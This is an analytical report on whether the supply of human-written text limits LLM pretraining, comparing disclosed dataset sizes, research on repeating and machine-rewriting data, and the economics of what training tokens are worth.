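At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, 10 to 15 trillion tokens in spring 2024 would become 58 to 86 trillion in spring 2026. The table compares this trend with runs whose size developers have disclosed.

| Model | Developer | Release | Trillions of tokens | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 | 10–15 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 | 14–22 |
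| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 | 18–27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | about 40, including images | 24–36 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | 24–36 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 | 32–48 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 | 50–75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 33 | 58–86 |
| Motif 3 | Motif | August 2026 | 12.5 | 77–116 |

Growth matched the trend for the first year, from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion, a factor of 2.4. Growth then stopped, and none of the later runs in the table matches Qwen3 or Llama 4 Scout. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used between 38 and 57 per cent of the tokens the trend implied.

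Most of these figures match the developers' own documents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion tokens for the Pro model and 32 trillion for the smaller Flash. Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) gives 27 trillion for the main stage and 28.5 trillion including later stages that teach the model to handle long documents and multi-step tasks. Sources disagree on the Llama 4 models. Meta's specifications, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces, put Scout at about 40 trillion and Maverick at about 22 trillion. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes the same numbers, but Epoch AI lists 30 trillion for both.

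One entry in Epoch AI's table would overturn the pattern. The table lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, at 150 trillion tokens, over three times the top of the trend. Epoch AI doesn't show how it got the number, and it lists the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released on the same day, at 23 trillion. Gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion parameters for each token, and dividing the table's estimate of its training compute by six times that parameter count gives about 160 trillion tokens. Epoch AI therefore seems to have inferred its figure from compute. If any of that compute went into reinforcement learning, the true amount of text is smaller.

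A forecaster can restart the calculation from the later evidence. Suppose the largest dataset in spring 2026 was 40 trillion tokens and the effective stock had grown to about 330 trillion. If datasets return to growing 2.4 times a year, training uses up the stock in late 2028. If they keep growing 1.6 times a year, as they did from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 40 trillion in 2026, that happens in 2031. Both dates are inside the original interval, so the slowdown is consistent with the 2024 forecast. However, no developer in the table came near 300 trillion tokens in 2025, which rules out the hundredfold overtraining scenario for all of them.

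### Why disclosed datasets stopped growing

Scarcity is the obvious possible explanation, and developers have been working hard to find extra text. Alibaba extracted trillions of tokens from PDFs with a vision model, generated trillions more with other models, and raised the number of languages in its training data from 29 to 119. Zhipu AI built a classifier to find useful facts in web pages of medium or low quality. It also made fresh copies of the major code-hosting sites and added more web pages containing code, but this increased its distinct code tokens by only 28 per cent.

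Developers also seem to use all the text they have on every model. Alibaba trained all its Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, on the same 36 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its Pro model on only about 3 per cent more text than Flash, although Pro used nearly four times the compute and would have needed twice the text under the square-root rule. This pattern would be expected if the supply of text determined the size of the dataset. But assembling a corpus is expensive, so a developer with plenty of text might still build only one.

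The strongest evidence against scarcity is how heavily these developers overtrain, because a developer short of text would build a larger model and train it on less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters, 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, for each token. Its training therefore took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24, operations. By the formula, a compute-optimal run of that size needs 5.7 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion, nearly six times as many. This comparison is rough, because the rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models that use all their parameters for every token.

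The change from one model to the next is more telling than the level:

| | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Growth in compute | Growth in text the square-root rule predicts | Actual growth in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro | 37 to 49 billion | 15 to 33 trillion | 400 to 670 | 2.9× | 1.7× | 2.2× |
| GLM-4.5 to GLM-5 | 32 to 40 billion | 23 to 28.5 trillion | 720 to 710 | 1.5× | 1.2× | 1.2× |

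If text had been the limit, the amount used in training would have grown more slowly than the rule predicts. Zhipu AI's grew just as predicted, and DeepSeek's grew faster. Both companies' training text grew modestly because their pretraining compute did too, at well below the fivefold yearly increase at the frontier. Text doesn't appear to have limited Meta either. Scout and Maverick each use 17 billion parameters per token, yet Meta trained Maverick on 18 trillion fewer tokens. Unless Scout's total consists largely of repeats, Meta had data it chose not to use.

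**A shift of effort to post-training** would explain why pretraining compute grew so slowly. Zhipu AI names computational cost and adaptability to real-world work as the main bottlenecks and does not list data among them. Much of its report covers three rounds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trains a single model to imitate them all. This extra training uses graded tasks and the models' own attempts, and needs little new web text. A breakdown of compute by training stage, for successive models from the same company, would settle the matter.

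**Selection** limits what disclosed runs can show about the leading companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of their training sets. DeepSeek puts its own model three to six months behind the frontier, and the V4-Pro run took about a fiftieth of the compute of Grok 4. At 5 × 10^26 operations, fivefold overtraining would take about 90 trillion tokens, so the leading companies could be on the 2.4-fold trend without outsiders knowing. But using the formula to argue that they are on the trend would be circular, because the formula assumes that text is available. A table of disclosed runs can reliably show only what companies with less compute are doing.

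**The token counts in the table include more than distinct human text**, which makes the shortfall larger. Llama 4's tokens include images, Qwen3's include trillions of machine-written tokens, and any of the totals may include repeats. The amount of distinct human text may also have grown more slowly than the totals. Differences in how programs split text into tokens are too small to matter here, even for Motif 3. About 70 per cent of the data that *Motif 3* describes comes from collections NVIDIA had already released, so the model's low total reflects a smaller company's budget more than the limits of supply.

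### Telling short supply from weaker demand

The number of tokens in a training run can stop growing because text is hard to get or because developers want less of it. The figure of 33 trillion tokens is consistent with both explanations, so a forecaster needs other evidence to tell which one is right.

| Evidence | If text ran short | If developers moved on to other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Price of good new text | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
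| Pretraining compute | Keeps growing while tokens level off | Slows along with tokens |
| Tokens per active parameter in successive models | Fall | Hold steady or rise |
| Passes over the best text | Increase | Stay about the same |
| Gain from adding a trillion fresh tokens | Large, but developers can't find the tokens | Small compared with spending the same money on post-training |

On tokens per parameter, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI fit the right-hand column. Developers rarely publish the other measures. DeepSeek (2026) says it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements, but gives neither amounts nor prices. Total spending on data is a cruder guide. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. But a developer that moves to post-training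 may also spend heavily on data such as expert demonstrations and graded tasks, so only spending on pretraining text distinguishes the two accounts.

The accounts can also both be true. If good text becomes harder to find, each further improvement from pretraining costs more, and a sensible developer moves its money to reinforcement learning before the text runs out. Tight supply then reduces demand for text, so the price may barely rise. Forethought describes this kind of substitution when it judges that scarce web text held back progress in 2025 while newer techniques made up the difference. Such substitution would leave tokens per parameter steady and pretraining compute growing slowly, as in the figures for GLM-5. Only the experiment in the last row of the table would detect it, by training otherwise identical models with and without the fresh text and comparing the improvement with what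 the same money buys elsewhere.

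## How far repetition and machine rewriting stretch a fixed body of text

A developer that runs short of text can buy more, train on the same text again, or have a model rewrite it. Repetition and rewriting require only computing power, so the better they work, the less the developer needs to pay for new writing. The 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues accounted for repetition but not rewriting.

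### The four-epoch result

Until 2023, most developers trained large models on each token only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to measure the effect of repeating data. The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters and were trained on up to 900 billion tokens. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and an identical model made one pass over 178 billion. The model trained on repeated data had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher.

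They then rewrote the scaling law so that D, the number of training tokens, became D', the number of fresh tokens that would have been worth as much:

D' = U + U × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one). The constant 15.4 comes from fitting the formula to 182 runs, and it implies that each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before.

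| Epochs | Worth in fresh text (multiples of U) | Worth of the last epoch alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 4.52 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 |

Training for four epochs on the same text gives 93 per cent of the value of training on four times as much fresh text. Hence the common rule that up to four epochs are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text.

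The lower rows are less reliable. A model trained on the same text too many times overfits, memorising the text and getting worse at predicting anything new. The formula can't represent this, because D' never falls, and Muennighoff and colleagues left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit. As they argued, a developer can always stop training before the loss rises, but that may mean stopping long before the 16.4-fold ceiling.

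### Text per parameter sets the limit

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repeats, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. The penalty grows with each repeat, and faster when the model is large relative to the amount of unique text.

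This changes the advice for a developer with spare compute. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the original scaling law gives an optimum of 700 million parameters and 10 epochs. The 2023 formula gives 950 million and 7, and the most detailed version of the new law gives 2.2 billion and 3. Lovelace and colleagues trained all three models and measured perplexities (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7 respectively, which favours the largest model with the fewest epochs.

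*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) reports the same pattern on a fixed set of one billion tokens of web text. A model with 127 million parameters did best at about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion did best at under 4. But when Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of epochs stayed close to four at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. So larger models do best with fewer epochs only when they have less text per parameter.

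Chai and Xiong also measured the value of repeated tokens directly, by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. In all their runs, a second epoch was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as fresh text. After that, the value depended on the total number of training tokens per parameter. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and after about ten at 300. At those values, five epochs make a corpus worth 3 times its size (1 + 4 × 0.5) and ten make it worth 5.5 times, so the multiplier of 3 to 5 in the 2024 estimate of the stock looks about right.

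These results are harder to apply to a large commercial model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses only some of its parameters (the active ones) for each token. Chai and Xiong's fitted rule puts the half-value point at 2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24 epochs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 670 training tokens per active parameter but only about 21 per parameter overall. The rule therefore gives 13 epochs if only active parameters count and fewer than 6 if all of them do. The experiments can't show which count is right because they used only models that apply all their parameters to every token.

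Studies also disagree about the direction of the effect. Qin and colleagues find that repeats lose value as tokens per parameter rise, and they expect the four-epoch rule to hold only for models of about 3 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. They inferred the value of a repeat from a fitted curve, a method that Chai and Xiong show magnifies tiny errors in the loss. Chai and Xiong took the value from measured runs instead. Their method is more convincing, though they used it only on models with at most 361 million parameters.

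### Training methods that get more from each token

Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which discourages large parameter values and so makes memorising harder. Most developers set weight decay at 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent, and the largest models that Kim and colleagues trained performed best when it was over 30 times the usual level.

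Kim and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited compute, combining strong weight decay, repetition and the averaging of many models would get as much from 200 million tokens as the standard recipe gets from about a billion. They also trained one small model to imitate an average of eight, which takes less compute to run and kept 83 per cent of the benefit. When they continued training an existing model on mathematics, repetition and averaging on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on the full 73 billion.

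Two smaller gains come from varying the model's input on each pass. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the model on a second version of each passage with random tokens hidden, which they estimate is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much distinct text. Chai and Xiong split words into tokens differently on each pass. This made training slightly worse at 4 epochs or fewer, but removed about three-quarters of the damage from increasing the number of epochs from 4 to 16.

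Multiplying these figures together would be a mistake, because Kim and colleagues' baseline already included repetition and Xu and colleagues' already included strong weight decay. The experiments are also tiny, since 200 million tokens is a hundred-thousandth of a 20-trillion-token corpus. And the methods use a lot of compute to save text, which makes little sense for developers that overtrain as heavily as those with disclosed training sets do.

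Xu and colleagues also found that the harm from limited text grows with model size. The scaling law treats this harm as independent of model size, so the worked example of a developer capped at 300 billion tokens probably understates how far that developer falls behind.

### Scarce text inside a larger mixture

The four-epoch rule applies when a developer repeats all of its data. More often, a developer has plenty of ordinary web text but too little of something else, such as German or mathematics. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with over 2,000 training runs. The main series mixed between 50 million and 1 billion tokens of German with fresh English text. As training runs got longer, the best number of passes over the German text rose to between 15 and 20, because the fresh English kept the models from overfitting.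 French, Swahili, mathematics and scientific papers gave similar results.

Repetition can therefore make a small specialist collection much more useful. A developer with 50 billion tokens of specialist text could use it 15 times in a 20-trillion-token run, and it would still make up less than 4 per cent of the total. Other kinds of text can also help make up for a shortage. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of training data, even on tests of ordinary language.

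Repetition works better for some subjects than others. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematics can largely replace new mathematics, while code and medical text lose value when repeated. Chai and Xiong also found that, with 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, 12 epochs of web text still beat one, but 12 epochs of code were clearly worse than one. They link this to predictability, because repetition was most harmful for the sources with the least varied vocabulary.

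Sedova and colleagues also add to the evidence that strict filters stop helping when text is scarce. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1 per cent of a web dataset and 2.33 with the top 10 per cent.

How a developer arranges the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that showing a model each chunk of text several times in a row, rather than spreading the same repeats over the whole run, raised its loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte (the number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text). That is a very large difference for these experiments. Repeating a small part of the data many times is a separate danger. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated text at 10 per cent of training but drew it from smaller and smaller pools, so each text was repeated more often. According to Chai and Xiong, the damage in tests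 of this kind peaks at intermediate numbers of repeats. Developers therefore still have good reason to remove accidental duplicates, even if they plan to use the whole corpus four times.

### How rewriting works

Rewriting usually has four steps:

1. The developer chooses source documents, often good ones, although messy pages with useful content also work.
2. It prompts a language model to restate each document. The prompt might ask for clear prose in the style of an encyclopaedia, a set of questions and answers, a table or a tutorial.
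3. It filters the output, removing text that is garbled, too long or unfaithful to the source.
4. It mixes the rewrites with original text and trains on both.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) includes an example in which a sentence tracing the Delphi method to American military work in the 1950s and 1960s is rewritten as a question about where the method originated, followed by the answer. The rewrite adds no new fact, but it trains a model on the fact as the answer to a question a user might ask.

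Rewriting also takes compute. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, count four operations per rewritten token for each parameter of the rewriting model, two to read the source and two to write the new version. Training takes six operations per token for each parameter of the model being trained. If a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrites text for one with 22 billion, rewriting adds about 5 per cent to the compute needed to train on that text, compared with two-thirds if the two models are the same size.

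### Rewrites when text is plentiful

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages as clean prose or as questions and answers, and by writing new "textbooks" from keywords.

Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on web pages. But with a large data budget, a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web pages alone. The best share of rewrites settled at around 30 per cent. Model-written textbooks alone did notably worse than web pages, and mixtures containing them showed some signs of model collapse, the loss of variety that can follow from training on unfiltered model output.

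The speed-up probably overstates what a leading developer would gain. The web pages in this experiment were unfiltered, so part of the benefit came from tidying text that most developers would have cleaned or thrown away. Kang and colleagues also did not count the resources needed to produce the rewrites.

Roberts and colleagues corrected both problems. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages, and counted the compute used for rewriting as part of the total budget. They trained models with eleven shares of rewritten text and fitted a scaling law to the results. The best share rose with compute, from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10^18 operations to a predicted 32 per cent at 10^22. To check the prediction, they trained four models at 10^22 operations, with rewrites making up 0, 32, 50 and 100 per cent of the text. The 32 per cent model had the lowest average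 loss across 16 kinds of text, at 0.983 bits per byte, against 1.061 for the model trained without rewrites.

The results for each kind of text show where that improvement came from:

| Test text | No rewrites | 32% rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 |
| Tweets | 2.591 | 2.453 |
| Code in 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 |

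The rewrites made no difference on cleaned web pages, and the code test alone accounted for a third of the average gain. The rewriting model had trained on far more code than FineWeb-Edu contains, and its rewrites passed on some of what it had learned. On separate tests of mathematics and coding, scores were highest when the share of rewrites was 100 per cent. These results are good evidence that rewriting can fill a gap in coverage when the rewriting model has learned the missing subject, but much weaker evidence that it helps a model learn more from text the developer already has.

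### Rewrites against repetition

A leading developer can't get knowledge from a better model, because it is trying to build the best one. Roberts and colleagues simulated this situation with a fixed set of 5 billion tokens. For each model they wanted to improve, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass through the set. They showed the rewriter 1,000 sample rewrites by a stronger model so that it could follow the prompts, and then had it rewrite the whole set.

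Mixtures of originals and rewrites beat the best run on the originals alone at every model size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. The rewriting models contained little information that wasn't in the original text, so most of the gain must have come from training on that text in different forms. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 per cent at a budget equal to 3 epochs to 71 per cent at a budget equal to 24. Under the compute formula, a 71 per cent share leaves enough for only 4.8 passes over the originals. The best use of a large budget was therefore to repeat the originals only up to about the point the older rule suggests, and to use the rest for rewrites. The advantage depended on the task. On general question answering, plain repetition was still slightly better up to a budget of 6 epochs.

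Yu and Xiong's system, SynPro, goes further by training the rewriter. It rewards the rewriter for text that is well written, is faithful to the source, and should help the model being trained. When that model stops improving, the system updates the rewriter and generates a new batch. Yu and Xiong gave models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters a tenth of their compute-optimal amount of text. Measured by accuracy on nine tests, SynPro was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many distinct tokens as repetition. With SynPro, the two larger models beat models trained on an equivalent amount of fresh text.

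That last result calls for caution because rewriting text as questions and answers may help a model with the format of a test as well as its content. SynPro also uses FLAN, a collection of worked language tasks, to judge which text will help, and those tasks resemble the tests more than ordinary web pages do. Its rewriter started out as a general model trained on far more text than the small corpus in the experiment, so its rewrites may contain outside knowledge that the faithfulness checks missed.

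Qin and colleagues are much less optimistic. They fitted a scaling law to models of up to 600 million parameters and predicted that paraphrasing would be ineffective from 7 billion parameters upwards. Roberts and colleagues offer their model with 32 per cent rewrites, which has 22 billion parameters, as a counterexample. It is an imperfect one because the model had unlimited fresh text and a rewriter that knew more about code, and its budget allowed for only about 75 billion tokens, or 3 to 4 per parameter.

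The studies conflict less than they seem to. At 600 million parameters, Qin and colleagues found that repetition clearly beat paraphrasing only above about 8 distinct tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues' fixed-set models had between 2 and 9. Rewriting seems to work better than repetition when text is very scarce for the size of the model, and worse when it is less scarce. Neither study trained a model above 3 billion parameters on rewrites of a fixed set, so the value of rewriting to the largest models is uncertain.

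Rewriting also brings little further improvement after a point. Roberts and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by another team, whose lead author is also named Qin. The team had a 123-billion-parameter model write new mathematics text based on web documents, then used that text to continue training models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Improvement levelled off at around 300 billion synthetic tokens, and after fewer tokens for the larger models. Three hundred billion tokens would make up only 1.5 per cent of a 20-trillion-token training run.

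### What a rewrite can and cannot add

Rewriting can change a text's format, for example by turning a rambling page into an explanation or an exercise. It can also add emphasis. A fact that appears once in a corpus might appear in five wordings after rewriting, and a model learns it more easily from these than from five identical copies. A good rewriter can also spell out a conclusion that the source only implies.

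A rewriter can also add knowledge, but only what it learned from its own training. This added knowledge is probably a small part of the benefit for ordinary text. Kang and colleagues found that rewriters much larger than 8 billion parameters didn't reliably produce better training data, though larger models generally know more.

Rewriting can't supply a fact that is in neither the source nor the rewriter's training data. If nobody recorded how a company settles disputed invoices, a model asked to write about it can only guess. A wrong guess in a fluent tutorial is worse than a gap, because the next model will learn it as fact. Rewriting increases the quantity of text and often its quality, but it extends coverage only to things that some other model has already learned. The leading developer therefore gains very little coverage this way, though a developer that is behind can gain a lot.

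### Machine-written text in real training sets

Developers already rewrite text on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, including about 6.5 trillion by rewriting web pages, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code.

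| Model | Developer | Training tokens | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 15.6 trillion | None from other models |
| phi-4 (2024) | Microsoft | about 10 trillion | 55%: 40% synthetic, 15% web rewrites |
| Trinity Large (2025) | Arcee AI | 17 trillion | Up to about 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | NVIDIA | 25 trillion | At least 2.1 trillion tokens generated |

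The 40 per cent figure for Trinity Large is an estimate. Its developers drew the 17 trillion tokens from a pool of 20 trillion, and the estimate assumes that this pool included all 8 trillion synthetic tokens. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA applied five prompts to fairly good pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots. If training used each of the resulting tokens once, they made up about 8 per cent of the total.

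In the most extreme case, the French company Pleias trained two very small models on 200 billion tokens each, all from a synthetic dataset that began with 50,000 Wikipedia articles. That is 4 million training tokens per article for each model, though some of them may be repeats.

At shares of 40 to 55 per cent, machine-written text makes a training set 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as its human part. This measures only volume, and the experiments above give no reason to assume that a machine-written token is as useful as a fresh human one. The shares also aren't proof that human text was scarce, since Microsoft chose machine-written text for phi-4 partly because it considered such text better for teaching reasoning.

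### A worked choice: a fifth epoch or a rewritten copy

Suppose a developer has 5 trillion tokens of good text and is training a model with 100 billion parameters. It has completed four epochs and has the budget for about one more. It could train on the same text a fifth time or on a rewritten copy of the same length.

The fifth epoch takes 6 × 100 billion × 5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24, operations. By the 2023 formula, it is worth 0.80 of an epoch of fresh text, or about 4 trillion fresh tokens. Training on the rewritten copy takes the same number of operations, but producing the copy takes additional compute. A fair comparison assumes that the developer could use that additional compute for further repetition instead. The last column shows how much a rewritten token must be worth, relative to a fresh one, for the rewritten copy to beat repetition.

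| Size of rewriter | Extra cost of the rewritten copy | Value needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 1% | 0.81 |
| 8 billion | 5% | 0.84 |
| 100 billion | 67% | 1.30 |

A rewriter as large as the model being trained is hard to justify unless the compute it uses is spread over several models that train on the rewritten text. With a small rewriter, compute hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether a rewrite of text the model has already seen four times is worth more than four-fifths as much as fresh text.

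For clean, general prose, rewriting is probably not better than repetition. This developer has 50 distinct tokens per parameter, well into the range where Qin and colleagues found repetition better. Chai and Xiong's measurements suggest that the fifth epoch could be worth somewhat less than 0.80, which would strengthen the case for rewriting, but probably not by enough to change the choice.

The answer is different for the model in Roberts and colleagues' experiment, which had 3 billion parameters and 5 billion distinct tokens. It had 30 times as many parameters per distinct token, and its loss started to rise after the third epoch. A fifth epoch would make it worse, so even a mediocre rewrite would be the better choice.

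The developer with 5 trillion tokens can also split the corpus, repeating the prose and mathematics, which tolerate repetition well, and rewriting the code, which loses value after fewer repeats, along with any pages whose content is better than their writing. Before committing 3 × 10^24 operations, it could train two small models with the same 50 distinct tokens per parameter, give one the fifth epoch and the other the rewrites, and compare them on the tasks it cares about.

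## How scarcity changes what text is worth and how much is supplied

A developer that has repeated and rewritten its text as far as is useful can still try to buy more. The hopeful view of the data bottleneck is that the market will then bring out new supply. The argument has four premises:

1. Compute grows faster than the stock of text.
2. Each extra token therefore saves a developer more and more compute.
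3. Developers offer more money for text.
4. Higher offers lead owners to release text they already hold, convert other material into text, or pay people to write.

The claim about compute is the safest of these premises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the world's compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Villalobos and colleagues, by contrast, expect the stock of text to grow by at most 10 per cent a year. The other premises need closer examination, starting with what a token is worth.

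### The marginal value of a token

Suppose a developer wants a model with a particular loss. If it adds one per cent more text, the loss falls slightly, and the developer can then shrink the model until the loss is back where it started. The smaller model takes less compute. That saving is the marginal value of data, the most the developer should pay for the extra text. The scaling law, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, gives its size:

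1. One per cent more tokens lowers the loss by about 0.01 × b × B/D^b.
2. One per cent more parameters lowers the loss by about 0.01 × a × A/N^a.
3. Let r be the tokens' reduction divided by the parameters' reduction. With one per cent more text, the developer can remove r per cent of the parameters and keep the same loss.
4. Training compute is 6 × N × D. It rises by one per cent because there is more text and falls by r per cent because the model is smaller, so the net saving is (r − 1) per cent of the compute budget.

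At the compute-optimal point the two reductions are equal, so r = 1 and extra text is worth nothing, because training on it costs as much as it saves. If compute then grows k-fold while the text stays fixed, the developer can only enlarge the model. The size penalty shrinks by a factor of k^a, so r rises from 1 to k^a.

For a training run that costs $1 billion, uses 30 trillion tokens and has r = 2, one per cent more text saves one per cent of the budget. That is $10 million for 300 billion tokens, or about $33 per million tokens. With the corrected exponent of 0.3478, r reaches 2 when compute is about 7.3 times the balanced amount, so the balanced run on the same text would have cost about $136 million. The table shows how the value changes if the amount of text stays at 30 trillion tokens and the price of compute stays the same.

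| Compute, relative to the balanced run | Cost of the run | r | Value of a million extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $136 million | 1.0 | $0 |
| 2× | $272 million | 1.3 | $2.50 |
| 7.3× | $1 billion | 2.0 | $33 |
| 10× | $1.4 billion | 2.2 | $56 |
| 100× | $14 billion | 5.0 | $1,800 |
| 205× | $28 billion | 6.4 | $5,000 |

The value rises quickly because r and the budget both rise. Cheaper chips would slow this increase, since halving the price of compute halves every dollar figure in the table. The lower rows are also for models far too large for their text, and the scaling law is least accurate for such models.

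So the second premise is true only for a developer past the balanced point. At r = 2, a model would have between two and three training tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 670 per active parameter, which gives an r of about 0.27 by the same formula. On training costs alone, more text would cost DeepSeek more than it saved.

### Paying people to write

New typing is the only source of text with no natural limit, so its cost is a useful ceiling on the price of text. A person who types 40 words a minute produces 2,400 words, or about 3,000 tokens, an hour. At $15 an hour, that is $5,000 per million tokens, about 150 times the $33 in the example. According to the table, a developer would pay that much for ordinary prose only if a single training run cost about $28 billion and still used 30 trillion tokens.

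The ten million paid writers in the calculation by Villalobos and colleagues would cost the same per token. At $15 an hour, with no days off, they would earn $438 billion a year and write about 88 trillion tokens. If a developer with 30 trillion tokens bought the whole year's output, it would have nearly four times as much text as before, but would pay more than 400 times the cost of the run in the example.

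Both sums assume that writers never stop to think. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, make the same assumption with even lower costs, using 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. This gives about $1,700 per million tokens, still 50 times the value in the example. For comparison, they report that the fifteenth edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing, which is 80 cents for each of its 40 million words, or $640,000 per million tokens.

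### What the simple calculation omits

**Running costs** raise the value of text, because a smaller model is cheaper to use as well as to train. One per cent more text is worth (r − 1) per cent of the training cost plus r per cent of the expected running cost. If the developer in the example also expects to spend $1 billion running the model, the value triples to $100 per million tokens. The same adjustment explains DeepSeek's choice. With r at 0.27, extra text breaks even if the company expects to spend 2.7 times as much compute on running the model as on training it, and is worth adding if it expects to spend more. The 2.7 figure is rough, because the formula wasn't fitted to mixture-of-experts models.

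Reuse also raises the value of text. A developer can train its next model on the same text, so five runs like the one above would make a million tokens worth $167. But the saving doesn't apply to the whole research budget. Epoch AI finds that final training runs are a small share of research compute at the three companies it examined, and experiments that use only a sample of the text gain little from a larger corpus.

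The price worth paying for a token depends directly on its quality. If a token from a good textbook improves a model as much as ten ordinary ones, textbook text is worth $333 per million tokens, compared with $33 for ordinary text. Typed text at $5,000 per million tokens would have to be 150 times as useful as ordinary text to be worth its price.

**Coverage** is not in the formula, and researchers disagree about how it should affect the price. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) argues that data should cost more if it improves many tasks than if it helps with only one. The AI researcher will depue, in his 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*, expects obscure data to become more valuable as models improve. A dataset that adds one percentage point of performance may be worth little to a model that does half a job, but a great deal to one that does 99 per cent of a job and could now do all of it.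 His argument is convincing where the last one per cent decides whether a customer still needs a human, but it fails where people check the work anyway.

### Why developers may pay much less than text is worth

The value calculation gives the most a developer would pay. The price it pays depends on its alternatives, the cheapest of which is to copy text without paying. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, point out that free collections such as Common Crawl hold down prices in the commercial market. A seller of general web prose therefore has to offer something these collections lack.

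It is still uncertain whether free copying is lawful in the United States. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two 2025 rulings on similar facts. One court held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission, but that its use of books from pirate sites was not. Another held that Meta's training on pirated books was fair use, but stressed that better evidence from the plaintiffs could have changed the result. If buying a copy is enough to make training lawful, a book's shop price limits what its publisher can charge for training. Otherwise, the publisher can demand more.

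This uncertainty also makes licence fees poor evidence about the value of text. A cautious developer may pay mainly to avoid a lawsuit. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 public deals and found four connected with litigation. A fee might also cover text the developer has already used, in which case the training set doesn't grow.

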